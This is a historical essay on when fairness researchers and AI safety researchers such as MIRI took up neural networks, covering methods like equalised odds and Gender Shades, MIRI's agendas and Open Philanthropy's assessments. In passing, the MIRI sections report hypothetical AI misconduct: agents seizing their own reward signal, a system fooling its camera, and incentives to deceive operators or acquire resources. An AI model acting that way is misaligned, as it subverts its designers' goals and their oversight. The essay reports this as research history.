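*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes several of these early repairs. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders "massaged" the training data by ranking past applicants and switching the labels of some borderline cases. They changed a few refusals to acceptances in the disadvantaged group and a few acceptances to refusals in the other group. Calders and Sicco Verwer worked on naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the previous decade. One of their methods trained a separate model for each group, and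 another adjusted the model's probabilities after training until the disadvantaged group received enough positive decisions. Kamiran and others similarly adjusted trained decision trees by relabelling the leaves, the end points that determine a tree's decisions.

The field was small. Hort and colleagues found fewer than ten papers a year on reducing bias in classifiers from 2009 to 2016. The early methods described above would have been much the same if deep learning had never happened.

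### Similar people, similar chances

A more theoretical line of work began with *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), written by five researchers at Microsoft Research, IBM Research and the University of Toronto. They objected to the simplest idea of fairness, accepting the same share of every group. A bank can meet that target by lending to qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, leaving qualified people in the second group without loans.

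Their alternative is that similar people should get similar chances. Let d(x, y) be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, such as repaying a loan. The decision-maker gives each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, M(x), and must satisfy this condition for every pair:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

D is the distance between the two distributions. With only two outcomes, loan or no loan, D is the difference between the two applicants' chances of getting one. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and the first has a 70% chance, the second must have a chance between 60% and 80%. Mathematicians call this requirement a Lipschitz condition.

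The bank can still pursue its own interests within these limits. It specifies what each possible decision about each applicant would cost it. A computer then finds the decision probabilities that minimise the expected cost while satisfying the limit for every pair of applicants. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently, although 1,000 applicants already form 499,500 pairs.

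Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that justifying the distance metric d was among the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggested that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. The framework also differs from machine learning because it includes no trained model, neural or otherwise. Its linear program assigns a probability to each person on a list, but does not by itself determine how to treat the next applicant.

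### A borderline case in 2013

Three of the five, Richard Zemel, Toniann Pitassi and Cynthia Dwork, took up the problem of new applicants with Yu Wu and Kevin Swersky in *Learning Fair Representations*, which they presented at ICML in June 2013. Their method describes each person by resemblance to a small set of prototypes, which are invented typical applicants v₁ to v_K. The share of person x that belongs to prototype k is

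exp(−d(x, v_k)) / [exp(−d(x, v₁)) + … + exp(−d(x, v_K))]

so that nearby prototypes get large shares and distant ones get small shares. Training moves the prototypes to serve three aims at once. Both groups should have the same average share in each prototype, the shares should preserve enough information to rebuild the original data roughly, and they should predict the outcome well. A bank that sees only the shares then has little to go on if it wants to favour a group.

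The method is better treated as a forerunner of fairness research on deep networks. Zemel and colleagues presented it as a form of clustering, and it has none of the stacked layers that made the 2012 ImageNet winner different. With a squared distance, though, it computes the same thing as one layer of a neural network, because the terms that involve only x cancel and the formula becomes a set of weighted sums followed by a standard normalisation. On a generous reading, then, fairness researchers trained a small network three months before the Cagliari group attacked one. The idea behind the method reached deep networks two years later, partly through the same people.

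### The FAT/ML workshop, December 2014

Moritz Hardt, another of the five, and Solon Barocas of Princeton organised the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), held at NIPS in Montreal on 12 December 2014. The workshop abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (NIPS, 2014), refers to "growing anxieties" about machine learning in commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing. Hardt and Barocas were responding to a White House review of big data, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it and had called for more technical expertise to prevent this.

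They put four sets of questions to machine-learning researchers:

- How can a classifier be accurate without discriminating, and what would a meaningful formal definition of fairness be?
- How can designers make classifiers that are expressive and still easy to interpret?
- Does a classifier stay accurate once the public knows which signals it relies on?
- Are there practical ways to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy?

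All of them concern classifiers in general. The second gives a reason to avoid deep networks, because their millions of weights are hard to interpret.

According to the workshop book from NIPS (2014), a deep learning workshop ran on the same floor and during the same hours as the fairness workshop. The deep learning workshop's organisers included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng. Zemel sat on the NIPS board. If such proximity were enough to make researchers study deep networks, fairness researchers should have been studying them by then.

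Cathy O'Neil, who had left a job in industry in 2011 to study such questions and write a book about them, reported on the day in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). Flight cancellations made her miss the first two talks. Of those she heard:

- Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research argued for partnerships between social scientists and machine-learning specialists.
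- Michael Tschantz described experiments, done with Anupam Datta, in which fake users with clean browsers looked at Google ads. The "men" saw far more ads for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000 than the "women" did.
- Sorelle Friedler presented a repair that ranks people within their own group and then uses only the rank.
- Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed cryptographic proofs that an organisation had applied the same algorithm to everybody.

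David Robinson and Harlan Yu spoke about their work with policymakers and civil rights groups, and O'Neil joined the closing panel. Her account does not mention neural networks. Felten and Kroll's scheme would work for almost any algorithm, and Tschantz and Datta did not need to know what model Google used.

### Deep networks arrive in November 2015

In November 2015, two groups released fairness methods built on deep networks. One group was led by Christos Louizos and included Zemel, Swersky and Max Welling. Hardt and colleagues describe the group's method as an extension of the 2013 work with deep variational autoencoders. In an autoencoder, one network, the encoder, compresses a person's data into a short list of numbers called the code, and a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the data from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a range of likely codes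 instead of a single one.

Louizos and colleagues gave the decoder the person's group directly, so the encoder did not have to store it in the code. They also added a penalty to the loss when the codes of the two groups had different distributions. As in 2013, the result was a description of each person that left out the group and kept as much other information as possible.

The other group was Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey at the University of Edinburgh. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, had a second network check the code for them. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022), which follows their design, sets out its parts. An encoder e turns the data x into a code e(x), a decoder d rebuilds x from the code, and an adversary h tries to guess the protected group s from the code. If the code also has to support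 a decision, a further network f predicts the outcome y. Training works on a single quantity:

a × (error of d in rebuilding x) + b × (success of h in guessing s) + c × (error of f in predicting y)

The numbers a, b and c set how much each aim counts. Training alternates between small gradient steps that adjust the adversary's weights to raise the quantity and steps that adjust the other networks' weights to lower it. Early in training, some part of the code might usually be higher for men, which helps the adversary predict the group. Updates to the encoder then change that part, and the adversary has to use other differences between the groups. If the groups are of equal size and the code contains no information about them, the adversary can do no better than 50% accuracy.

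The "adversary" here is part of the training procedure, not a spammer or someone altering stop signs. It is more similar to the one in generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and others had introduced in 2014. In that method, one network makes fake images and another tries to detect them.

An adversary's failure to predict the group from the code does not prove that the code contains no information about it, since a larger network, or one trained for longer, may still succeed. Edwards and Storkey reported significant improvements over earlier fairness methods in most of their comparisons, but comparisons in this literature are unreliable. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) found that accuracies reported on the same census data differed by up to 17 percentage points across a set of papers that includes the work of 2013 and 2015. They attributed this to differences in how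 researchers had prepared and split the data.

The exact size of the improvement matters little for dating when fairness research took up deep learning. People working on fairness were clearly experimenting on neural networks a little over three years after the ImageNet result. The researchers were also deep-learning insiders. Zemel had written his doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton, and Welling had co-invented the variational autoencoder and was a general chair of NIPS in 2014.

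### Equalised odds

Hardt and colleagues presented the best-known fairness paper of 2016 at NIPS. They wanted a definition of fairness that a perfectly accurate model would always satisfy, but such a model can violate a requirement of equal acceptance rates. If half of one group and a fifth of another would repay a loan, a lender who predicted every case correctly would accept 50% of the first group and 20% of the second.

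Their criterion, equalised odds, compares people who have the same true outcome. Let Y be 1 if a person would repay and 0 if not, let Ŷ be 1 if the lender accepts, and let G be the person's group. Then for both values of y,

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y)

For y = 1 this means equal true positive rates: people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. For y = 0 it means equal false positive rates, so that people who would default also have the same chance. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and the lender's true and false positive rates are 80% and 10% in both:

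| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| … and the lender accepts (80%) | 40 | 16 |
| Would not repay | 50 | 80 |
| … and the lender accepts (10%) | 5 | 8 |
| **Accepted in total** | **45** | **24** |

The lender satisfies equalised odds while accepting 45% of group A and 24% of group B. Many people would still find that unfair, especially if past discrimination is why fewer people in group B can repay. The lender also fails another plausible fairness criterion, that accepted applicants should be equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to. Of the people it accepts, 89% repay in group A (40 of 45) but only 67% in group B (16 of 24). The exam researchers of the 1970s had found the same kind of conflict between fairness criteria.

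Hardt and colleagues also proposed equal opportunity, a weaker criterion that drops the condition on people who would default and is the same as Cole's 1973 definition.

A lender can enforce either criterion without retraining the model. For example, a model might accept 80% of the people who would repay in group A but only 60% in group B. Rejecting a random quarter of the people it accepts in group A lowers the first figure to 60%, which satisfies equal opportunity but helps nobody in group B. Accepting a random half of the people it rejects in group B raises the second figure to 80%, but also accepts half of the defaulters the model would have rejected. A small linear program finds the cheapest mixture of such changes. Since both remedies are unattractive, the lender has a reason to collect better data on group B, which Hardt and colleagues consider an advantage of their approach.

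They called their criterion "oblivious" because checking it requires only each person's group, decision and outcome, not knowledge of how the model works. They saw this as a practical necessity, since companies often keep their models secret. They demonstrated the method on FICO scores, the credit scores that US lenders use.

Fairness researchers can check equalised odds in the same way for a deep network as for a points system on paper, whereas an attacker who uses a deep network's gradient to make adversarial examples has to work with that network or a substitute. A fairness result that covers every model also covers neural networks, but nobody has to train or test one to obtain it, so it would be a stretch to call this studying them.

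### Words and faces

Neural networks were harder to avoid in language and vision, where they had become the usual tools. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Boston University and Microsoft Research examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They used an embedding that Google had trained on news articles with word2vec, which learns the numbers by predicting which words occur near each other. Words used in similar ways therefore get similar lists. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" with "homemaker".

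The researchers found a direction g in this space, of length 1, that separates words like "he" from words like "she". For a word w that ought to be neutral, such as "programmer", they removed the part that lies along it:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

The term w · g measures how far the word leans towards one gender, and the change sets it to zero. Crowd workers judged 19% of the analogies generated from the original embedding to be stereotyped, compared with 6% after the change. But in 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that much of the bias remained. Words with similar stereotypes were still close together, and a classifier could recover their original leaning.

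Word2vec is a shallow network with a linear hidden layer, so fairness research on it was hardly research on deep learning. It did extend fairness research to word embeddings, which many deep language systems used as their first layer.

The fairness community got its own conference, FAT* (now ACM FAccT), which first met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018, with 17 peer-reviewed papers, 6 tutorials and more than 450 people expected. The organisers wanted lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. The two keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor who spoke on when discrimination is wrong. The call for papers, *Important Dates and Links*, listed "fairness-aware data mining" first among its topics, almost ten years after the Pisa paper.

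The programme, ACM FAccT's *Friday, February 23 Livestream*, had five paper sessions, including one on computer vision and language. Bolukbasi and two of his co-authors gave a tutorial on word embeddings. Other papers dealt with targeted advertising, predictive policing, recommender systems and screening calls about child abuse. It is not always possible to tell from a title which models a paper used, but the conference clearly did not focus on deep learning.

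The vision session included *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research. They tested three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing collections of test faces were mostly of light-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They labelled each face by gender and by skin type, on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and grouped the skin types into lighter and darker. Then they sent every picture to each service and counted the mistakes:

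| Service | Error, all faces | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The errors were concentrated in particular combinations of gender and skin colour, so looking at either alone would have hidden part of the problem. Buolamwini and Gebru did not need access to the companies' unpublished models, because their audit used the same three columns of data as equalised odds: group, answer and truth. The audit was still almost certainly a test of deep neural networks, because companies used little else for faces by then. Gebru had come to fairness from computer vision. Her doctoral supervisor at Stanford was Fei-Fei Li, who had started ImageNet.

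### How much of the work used neural networks?

A few well-known papers do not establish what most fairness researchers were doing. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, give a broader picture. They searched seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops, from 2014 to June 2021, for titles containing words such as "fair", "bias" or "discriminat", and discarded the papers that used these words in another sense. That left 558 articles. The table gives the number that used each of four datasets, with sizes from Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, and, for CelebA, from Han and colleagues:

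| Dataset | Contents | Size | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | US census records from 1994, used to predict an income above $50,000 | 48,842 people | 118 |
| COMPAS | US defendants, used to predict reoffending within two years | 7,214 people | 81 |
| German Credit | Bank customers from 1973 to 1975, used to predict credit risk | 1,000 people | 35 |
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities | 202,599 images | 16 |

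The three most popular datasets are tables about people, with one row per person. CelebA, the most popular image dataset, ranked seventh. These rankings may understate the field's interest in deep learning, for two reasons. A neural network can take a table as input, and the deep networks of 2015 did, with the Adult data among their test cases. Fabris and colleagues also left out ready-made word embeddings, so their count misses some of the work on language.

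Counts of models are more direct evidence. Hort and colleagues surveyed 341 papers on reducing bias, dating up to July 2022, and recorded which classifiers each paper used. Logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, appeared in 140 papers and neural networks in 102. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, appeared in 45, SVMs in 37, single decision trees in 36 and naive Bayes in 24. Of the 324 papers that reported experiments, just under a third used a neural network.

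The survey covers only methods for tabular data, so neural networks must have had a higher share in fairness research as a whole. Hort and colleagues' yearly figures imply that no more than about 120 of the 341 papers had appeared by the end of 2018, but the survey does not break down its totals for each model by year. If neural networks became more popular over time, as seems likely, their share before 2019 was below a third. On tabular data, at least, they had not become common practice by 2018, and probably not by 2022 either.

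Fairness researchers did not study neural networks from the start. Deep networks first appeared in their work seven years after the Pisa paper. ImageNet is a better starting point for measuring the delay, which was then about 37 months, compared with 15 for research on adversarial examples. No research agenda about the fairness of neural networks stands out before 2018, since the 2014 workshop's questions applied to any classifier. The large shift to neural networks came later, with language models.

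The data and decisions that fairness researchers studied explain their delay in taking up deep learning better than distance from machine learning does. Lenders and courts scored people on a few dozen facts, and simpler models often do better on datasets as small as German Credit. Hort and colleagues found more bias-reduction papers at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS (38) and ICML (27) than at the fairness conference FAccT (13), yet logistic regression was still the most common model. Hardt's work in 2016 also fits this explanation. He used credit scores in a fairness paper released that October, although he was at Google and had also been working with deep networks. In November, he and several colleagues released a widely read paper on why such networks generalise to new data, for which they had trained many of them on images.

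## 2000 to 2017: AI safety research outside machine learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded what became MIRI in 2000 to build an advanced AI, not to study its dangers. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but he came to think this was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem, how to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. From about 2006 to 2012 its staff mostly built up a community of people interested in such risks, and technical research became their main work only in 2013. The ImageNet result was a few months old by then, so MIRI chose a research programme without neural networks after the best evidence for them had arrived,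 although many of its questions predated that result.

The programme had four main themes:

- **Goal specification.** How can designers state a goal so that a very capable system does what they meant? In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of idealised agent would take control of their own reward signal instead of earning it. Rats in the 1950s did much the same when they pressed a lever wired to their brains' reward circuits and ignored food.
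- **Decision theory.** How should an agent choose when others can predict its choice or run copies of it? Two copies of one program will make the same move in a game where each gains by betraying the other. A theory that counts only what a choice causes still tells both to betray.
- **Logical uncertainty.** Probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, but no real reasoner has time to prove everything. Someone who has not worked out the trillionth digit of pi should presumably give each digit a 10% chance, and the standard theory has no room for that.
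- **Reasoning about successors.** When can an AI system trust a more capable system that it builds?

In *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) turned these themes into a list of open problems. They looked for problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that nobody could safely leave to an early AI system.

### A problem for pencil and paper

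The question about successors shows why this work needed no trained network. Suppose an AI system takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is good. It is deciding whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The successor will find proofs that the original system has not found, so the original cannot check every future action in advance. It has to rely on a general principle:

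if T proves that an action is good, then the action is good

This looks harmless, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way. Write □P for "T proves P". For any statement P, Löb showed that

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements that T proves anyway. If T could prove this for every statement, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. A system whose T is free of contradictions therefore cannot establish the principle, and it cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve a successor with a weaker formal system, but that successor could only approve one with a weaker system still, and each generation could prove less than the last.

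Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. Their argument depends only on the rule the agent follows, so experimenting on a network would not have helped them. The result is also limited, because neural networks do not choose actions by finding formal proofs. MIRI's researchers moved away from proofs too, and its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that most of the progress on successors had come from methods that use probabilities instead.

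### The argument for theory first

Nate Soares, MIRI's director, defended this kind of research in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). MIRI had three researchers at the time and many possible problems to work on. Soares chose among them by asking what MIRI would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler.

Soares began with the danger of building something powerful without knowing why it works. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning design lacked the capacitors that human engineers use. Instead, it used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless the simulation included radio waves. Soares expected smarter-than-human systems to find many more such solutions, and concluded that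 their designers would need to understand the search as well as test it. He noted that deep-learning researchers often worked without this understanding. He accepted that trial and error had produced useful applications, but he did not think it would be enough for a superintelligent system.

The argument then removes the limits on computing power. Imagine a computer the size of Jupiter and a sealed, indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. Soares says we already know how to write a program that gets very good at this. It treats every possible program, up to some length, as a guess about what is inside the box, and throws out the guesses that conflict with what it has seen. It then rates each plan:

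value of a plan = sum over the remaining guesses of 2^(−length of the guess in bits) × the score that the guess predicts

Shorter guesses get more weight, so a guess that is 10 bits shorter gets 1,024 times as much. The program carries out the plan with the highest value. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works roughly this way. In principle, it can handle any task that comes with a score.

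If the same computer were instead given the goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible, no box would give it a score. It would have to find the carbon atoms in its own guesses about the world and count those bonded to four others. But each guess is an arbitrary program that predicts observations, with no label showing which part represents a carbon atom. Even if the designers found the right part, the computer might later discover that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and the goal would still have to work after that change. The designers could provide a score by adding a reward button for themselves to press, but the computer would then be maximising button presses. Nobody knew how to write the diamond program even with unlimited computing power, so Soares thought the problem needed a new idea rather than faster hardware.

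In a footnote, he called deep learning "a very powerful and exciting tool" for problems that people could already solve by brute force. He wrote that such problems mattered for making AI more capable, but less for making it safe. So by 2015, MIRI's director was impressed by deep learning but had a reason to work on something else.

Soares supported the approach with examples from history. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that could play perfectly by searching through every line of play. No computer can complete that search, but Deep Blue used shortcuts to search through possible moves when it beat the world champion almost half a century later. Soares inferred that anyone who cannot say how to write a program to solve a problem on a Jupiter-sized computer is probably not ready to write a practical one. He also pointed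 to Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who developed their theory of computation before modern computers existed.

### Where the argument holds and where it depends on the kind of AI

The distinction between a reward and what it stands for applies to any learning system. A neural network trained to earn points learns to earn points, whatever its trainers wanted the points to measure. Soares's warning about tests also applies however an AI is built, since testers can only look for failures in the conditions they think to include.

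The claim that a solution in principle should come before practice is weaker. Critics on MIRI's research forum replied that Charles Babbage had designed a general computer about a century before Turing, and that Konrad Zuse had built one, possibly without knowing Turing's work. Engineers had made similar progress with neural networks. Soares himself granted that researchers could probably have made a lot of progress with neural networks without probability theory, but he thought they would have struggled to make the networks highly reliable.

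Jacob Cannell, a commenter on Soares's essay, objected that assuming unlimited computing power could make a problem look harder than it is. A real system has to use rough models, and Cannell thought that children learn values and a picture of the world together, starting small. Another commenter argued that the puzzle about carbon atoms arises only because AIXI looks for one true model of the world. A system with limited resources would use several models at different levels of detail, and would need to keep the meaning of "carbon" consistent across them. The commenter thought this looked like a question for machine-learning experiments.

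Soares answered that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have said the same about their piles of hand-written rules. Then Judea Pearl and others worked out how to reason with networks of probabilities, and a better theory replaced many of the rules. He expected a programmer from the future to be able to explain the algorithm an AI uses to build its picture of the world. He wondered whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

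Cannell's view proved more accurate. Today's language models can explain what a carbon atom is and how quantum mechanics changed the idea, though nobody wrote the data structure that Soares was looking for. Soares was wrong that people would need the theory before they could build such systems. They may still need it to build them safely, since designers can build a network that talks about diamond without knowing how to give it the goal of making some.

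### A failed forecast and a deliberate bet

Around 2021, a critic wrote in an online discussion that MIRI had bet heavily against neural networks and lost. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, agreed that MIRI had bet against them in two senses. First, Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to be a big deal, and had thought that something other than neural networks or hand-written logic would reach milestones such as mastering the board game Go. Second, MIRI had judged that nobody could align deep learning as it stood, so it looked for a kind of AI that would be easier to align. Bensinger said the staff thought this would probably fail but was worth trying because so much was at stake.

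Yudkowsky's forecast was wrong. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that combined deep networks with search, beat one of the world's best Go players. MIRI acknowledged in 2017 that computers had needed fewer new ideas to win at Go than might have been expected, and its researchers became more inclined to expect human-level AI before 2035. The decision to look for alternatives is harder to refute, because if deep networks are powerful and impossible to control, their success makes the search for something else more urgent. Bensinger said that MIRI remained as pessimistic as ever about aligning them.

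His account is retrospective, and it makes MIRI's early reasoning sound more focused on deep learning than its documents do. In 2015 Soares wrote that MIRI did not distinguish between types of AI software, and he presented its research problems as useful to study whichever type came first. In the same essay, however, he said that a highly reliable system would need at least some parts built from scratch for safety. *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) took a firmer position, warning that most approaches to human-level AI would take years of extra work to align after the fact and urging developers to steer towards designs they could understand. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares (2018) said that one of MIRI's aims was to find new foundations for optimisation to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks.

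By 2018, MIRI thought it more likely than before that advanced AI would resemble existing machine learning, but it was looking for an alternative to it. Pessimism about aligning neural networks can explain that choice, but a failure to predict their rise cannot. The evidence for the years before 2016 is more mixed, and that failure may have mattered more then.

### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

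MIRI did try to work on systems like neural networks for about a year. In May 2016, it announced that half of its research team would study what happens if techniques similar to the machine learning of the time lead to AI as capable as people (MIRI 2016). MIRI's stated reason was that deep learning had shown how far fairly simple methods could go. Jessica Taylor, who led the project, dated the idea to around March 2016, the month of AlphaGo's victory. She had come to think that safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning, and some colleagues had started to expect advanced AI sooner.

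*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) set out eight problems in July 2016, nearly 46 months after the ImageNet contest. It illustrated one of them with an old story about an army's neural network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in its training photographs stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would notice it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask about it.

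Their other problems were similar. A machine that has studied 100 burritos should make ordinary burritos, not tiny ones that barely count. A machine told to put a strawberry in a room should do so rather than fool its own camera, a smaller version of the diamond problem. A program that writes stories should also report facts that help a person judge them, such as whether it plagiarised. The remaining problems were how to imitate people safely, limit side effects, stop when a result is good enough, and remove any incentive to deceive operators or acquire resources.

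Taylor and colleagues cited Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper on adversarial examples, which describes how confidently neural networks give wrong answers to them, and mentioned spammers who adapt to filters. But they wanted much stronger guarantees than most machine-learning researchers did, such as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". They rejected an existing technique that gives a set of possible answers containing the right one about 95% of the time, because a single error could be catastrophic.

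Soares graded MIRI's progress each year from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and recorded his predictions in advance. The machine-learning agenda fell mostly under error tolerance, which means keeping a system safe when its goal is slightly wrong, and value specification, which means getting the goal right:

| Area of research | 2015 result | 2016 prediction | 2016 result | 2017 prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
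| Logical uncertainty and related theory | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about successors | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

These grades are one person's assessment of his own organisation. Still, the two areas that covered the new agenda were the only ones that fell short of his predictions in 2016, and he expected little from them in 2017.

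Taylor (2017), in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, wrote that she had dropped the work mainly because the problems were too hard. She had chosen them because they seemed important and perhaps solvable, without a strong sense of how to solve them. They also turned out to be a poor fit for pure theory, since it was unclear what mathematical statement would count as a solution to the strawberry problem. She strongly preferred theory to experiments and called this a personal bias. Though officially in charge of the agenda, she had spent most of her time on other things, including logical induction, MIRI's main result on logical uncertainty. Her list of what the agenda had produced contains some ideas about ambiguity, which she thought were probably a dead end, and no experiments. Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, another of the agenda's four authors, had left MIRI by the time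 of its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

The start of this episode fits the outlook explanation. Taylor and her colleagues changed their research subject after changing their minds about what mattered, while staying in the same jobs. But although they believed that advanced AI might resemble neural networks, they did not train any. Taylor's reasons have more to do with the problems she chose and the methods she liked than with a belief that networks were irrelevant.

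### Who read the papers

MIRI's researchers published mostly outside machine-learning venues. The 2014 agenda went into a Springer anthology about the technological singularity, according to MIRI's page for the agenda. In 2015, a workshop on AI and ethics accepted a paper by Stuart Armstrong, who also worked with MIRI, on motivating an AI to choose the right values. One exception was a theoretical paper that Jan Leike wrote with Taylor and Benya Fallenstein for the 2016 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which machine-learning researchers attend.

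MIRI's researchers were also in contact with people who trained neural networks. One of them, who defended the theoretical approach on the institute's forum, was taking a master's degree in AI and said that machine learning informed much of the work. He or she ruled posts about deep learning's performance on standard tasks off topic there, but welcomed posts on whether it could learn human values. When MIRI announced the 2016 agenda, it thanked Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, both then at Google Brain, for discussions. MIRI took up the new subject partly because it hoped this would make collaboration with machine-learning researchers easier. Taylor later concluded that trying to make research understandable to outsiders could make it worse, because outsiders were less able to tell good alignment research from bad.

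In 2016, the funder Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and asked computer science professors and its own technical advisers to assess five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) records a consensus that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations. It gave $3.75 million more in 2017, in good part because of a very positive review of logical induction by a leading machine-learning researcher. Before that review, Open Philanthropy had found nobody of comparable standing in the field who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's research, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017).

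Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design in 2017. This research includes the work on decision theory, logical uncertainty and successors. Dewey and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write down the case for it. In the version he found most convincing, people who do not understand how an AI should reason will make many design mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic.

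Dewey agreed that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's theory would prevent them. He could find no case in which a complete formal theory like it had helped predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He argued that if the theory were going to apply to advanced AI, some of it should already apply to current AI, especially if the two were similar. He put the chance that it would apply at about 25%. He was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising, above all training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Overall, he estimated a 10% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help developers build aligned AI, or 20% if little other alignment research was done.

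Dewey's figures are rough, and he put question marks after the 25% and the 75%. He still wanted somebody to do the work, because few others would and 10% was not negligible. Much of his hope for it was that advanced AI might not look much like the systems of 2017.

Soares replied that some small early decisions do lasting damage. In the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length, and programmers were still finding security holes from this decades later. He thought a careful team without the right theory would most likely be unable to build advanced AI, or would see that its system was misaligned but be unable to fix it. He did not claim that an AI system's code had to be free of errors. He thought AIXI was a poor precedent to judge by because it mostly combined ideas that the field already used. He considered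 the theories of Shannon, Turing and Thomas Bayes better examples, and Bayes's theory still helps machine-learning researchers justify their methods.

The two men disagreed partly about what AI would be like, but Dewey also considered whether the cool reception came from MIRI's being outside academia. Its researchers wrote very differently from academics, which could have put readers off. Dewey thought this was only part of the explanation. The reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and some had found several of them new and impressive. His technical advisers, who knew the work better, agreed with the reviewers. He also noted that machine-learning researchers had taken up other problems on MIRI's list, such as how to specify values and how to make an AI accept correction, so they were willing to read what MIRI wrote.

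Dewey treated philosophers differently. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was an important advance, and he blamed social barriers and poor communication for the fact that few professional philosophers had taken it up. He had talked to a few philosophers who had studied the work seriously and thought well of it, and he knew of no comparable group in AI. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes his assessment depend heavily on the technical advisers, whose opinion was probably his most important evidence. The advisers were not neutral, since four of Open Philanthropy's advisers had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a rival agenda from inside machine learning, as MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the first grant.

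## 2015 to 2018: AI safety research inside machine learning

Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had known MIRI since at least 2013, when they and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy met its staff to discuss its strategy. Like MIRI, they took the risks of advanced AI seriously, but by 2015 both worked in machine learning. Few people did both, and those who did can help to separate the effect of working in machine learning from the effect of taking those risks seriously.

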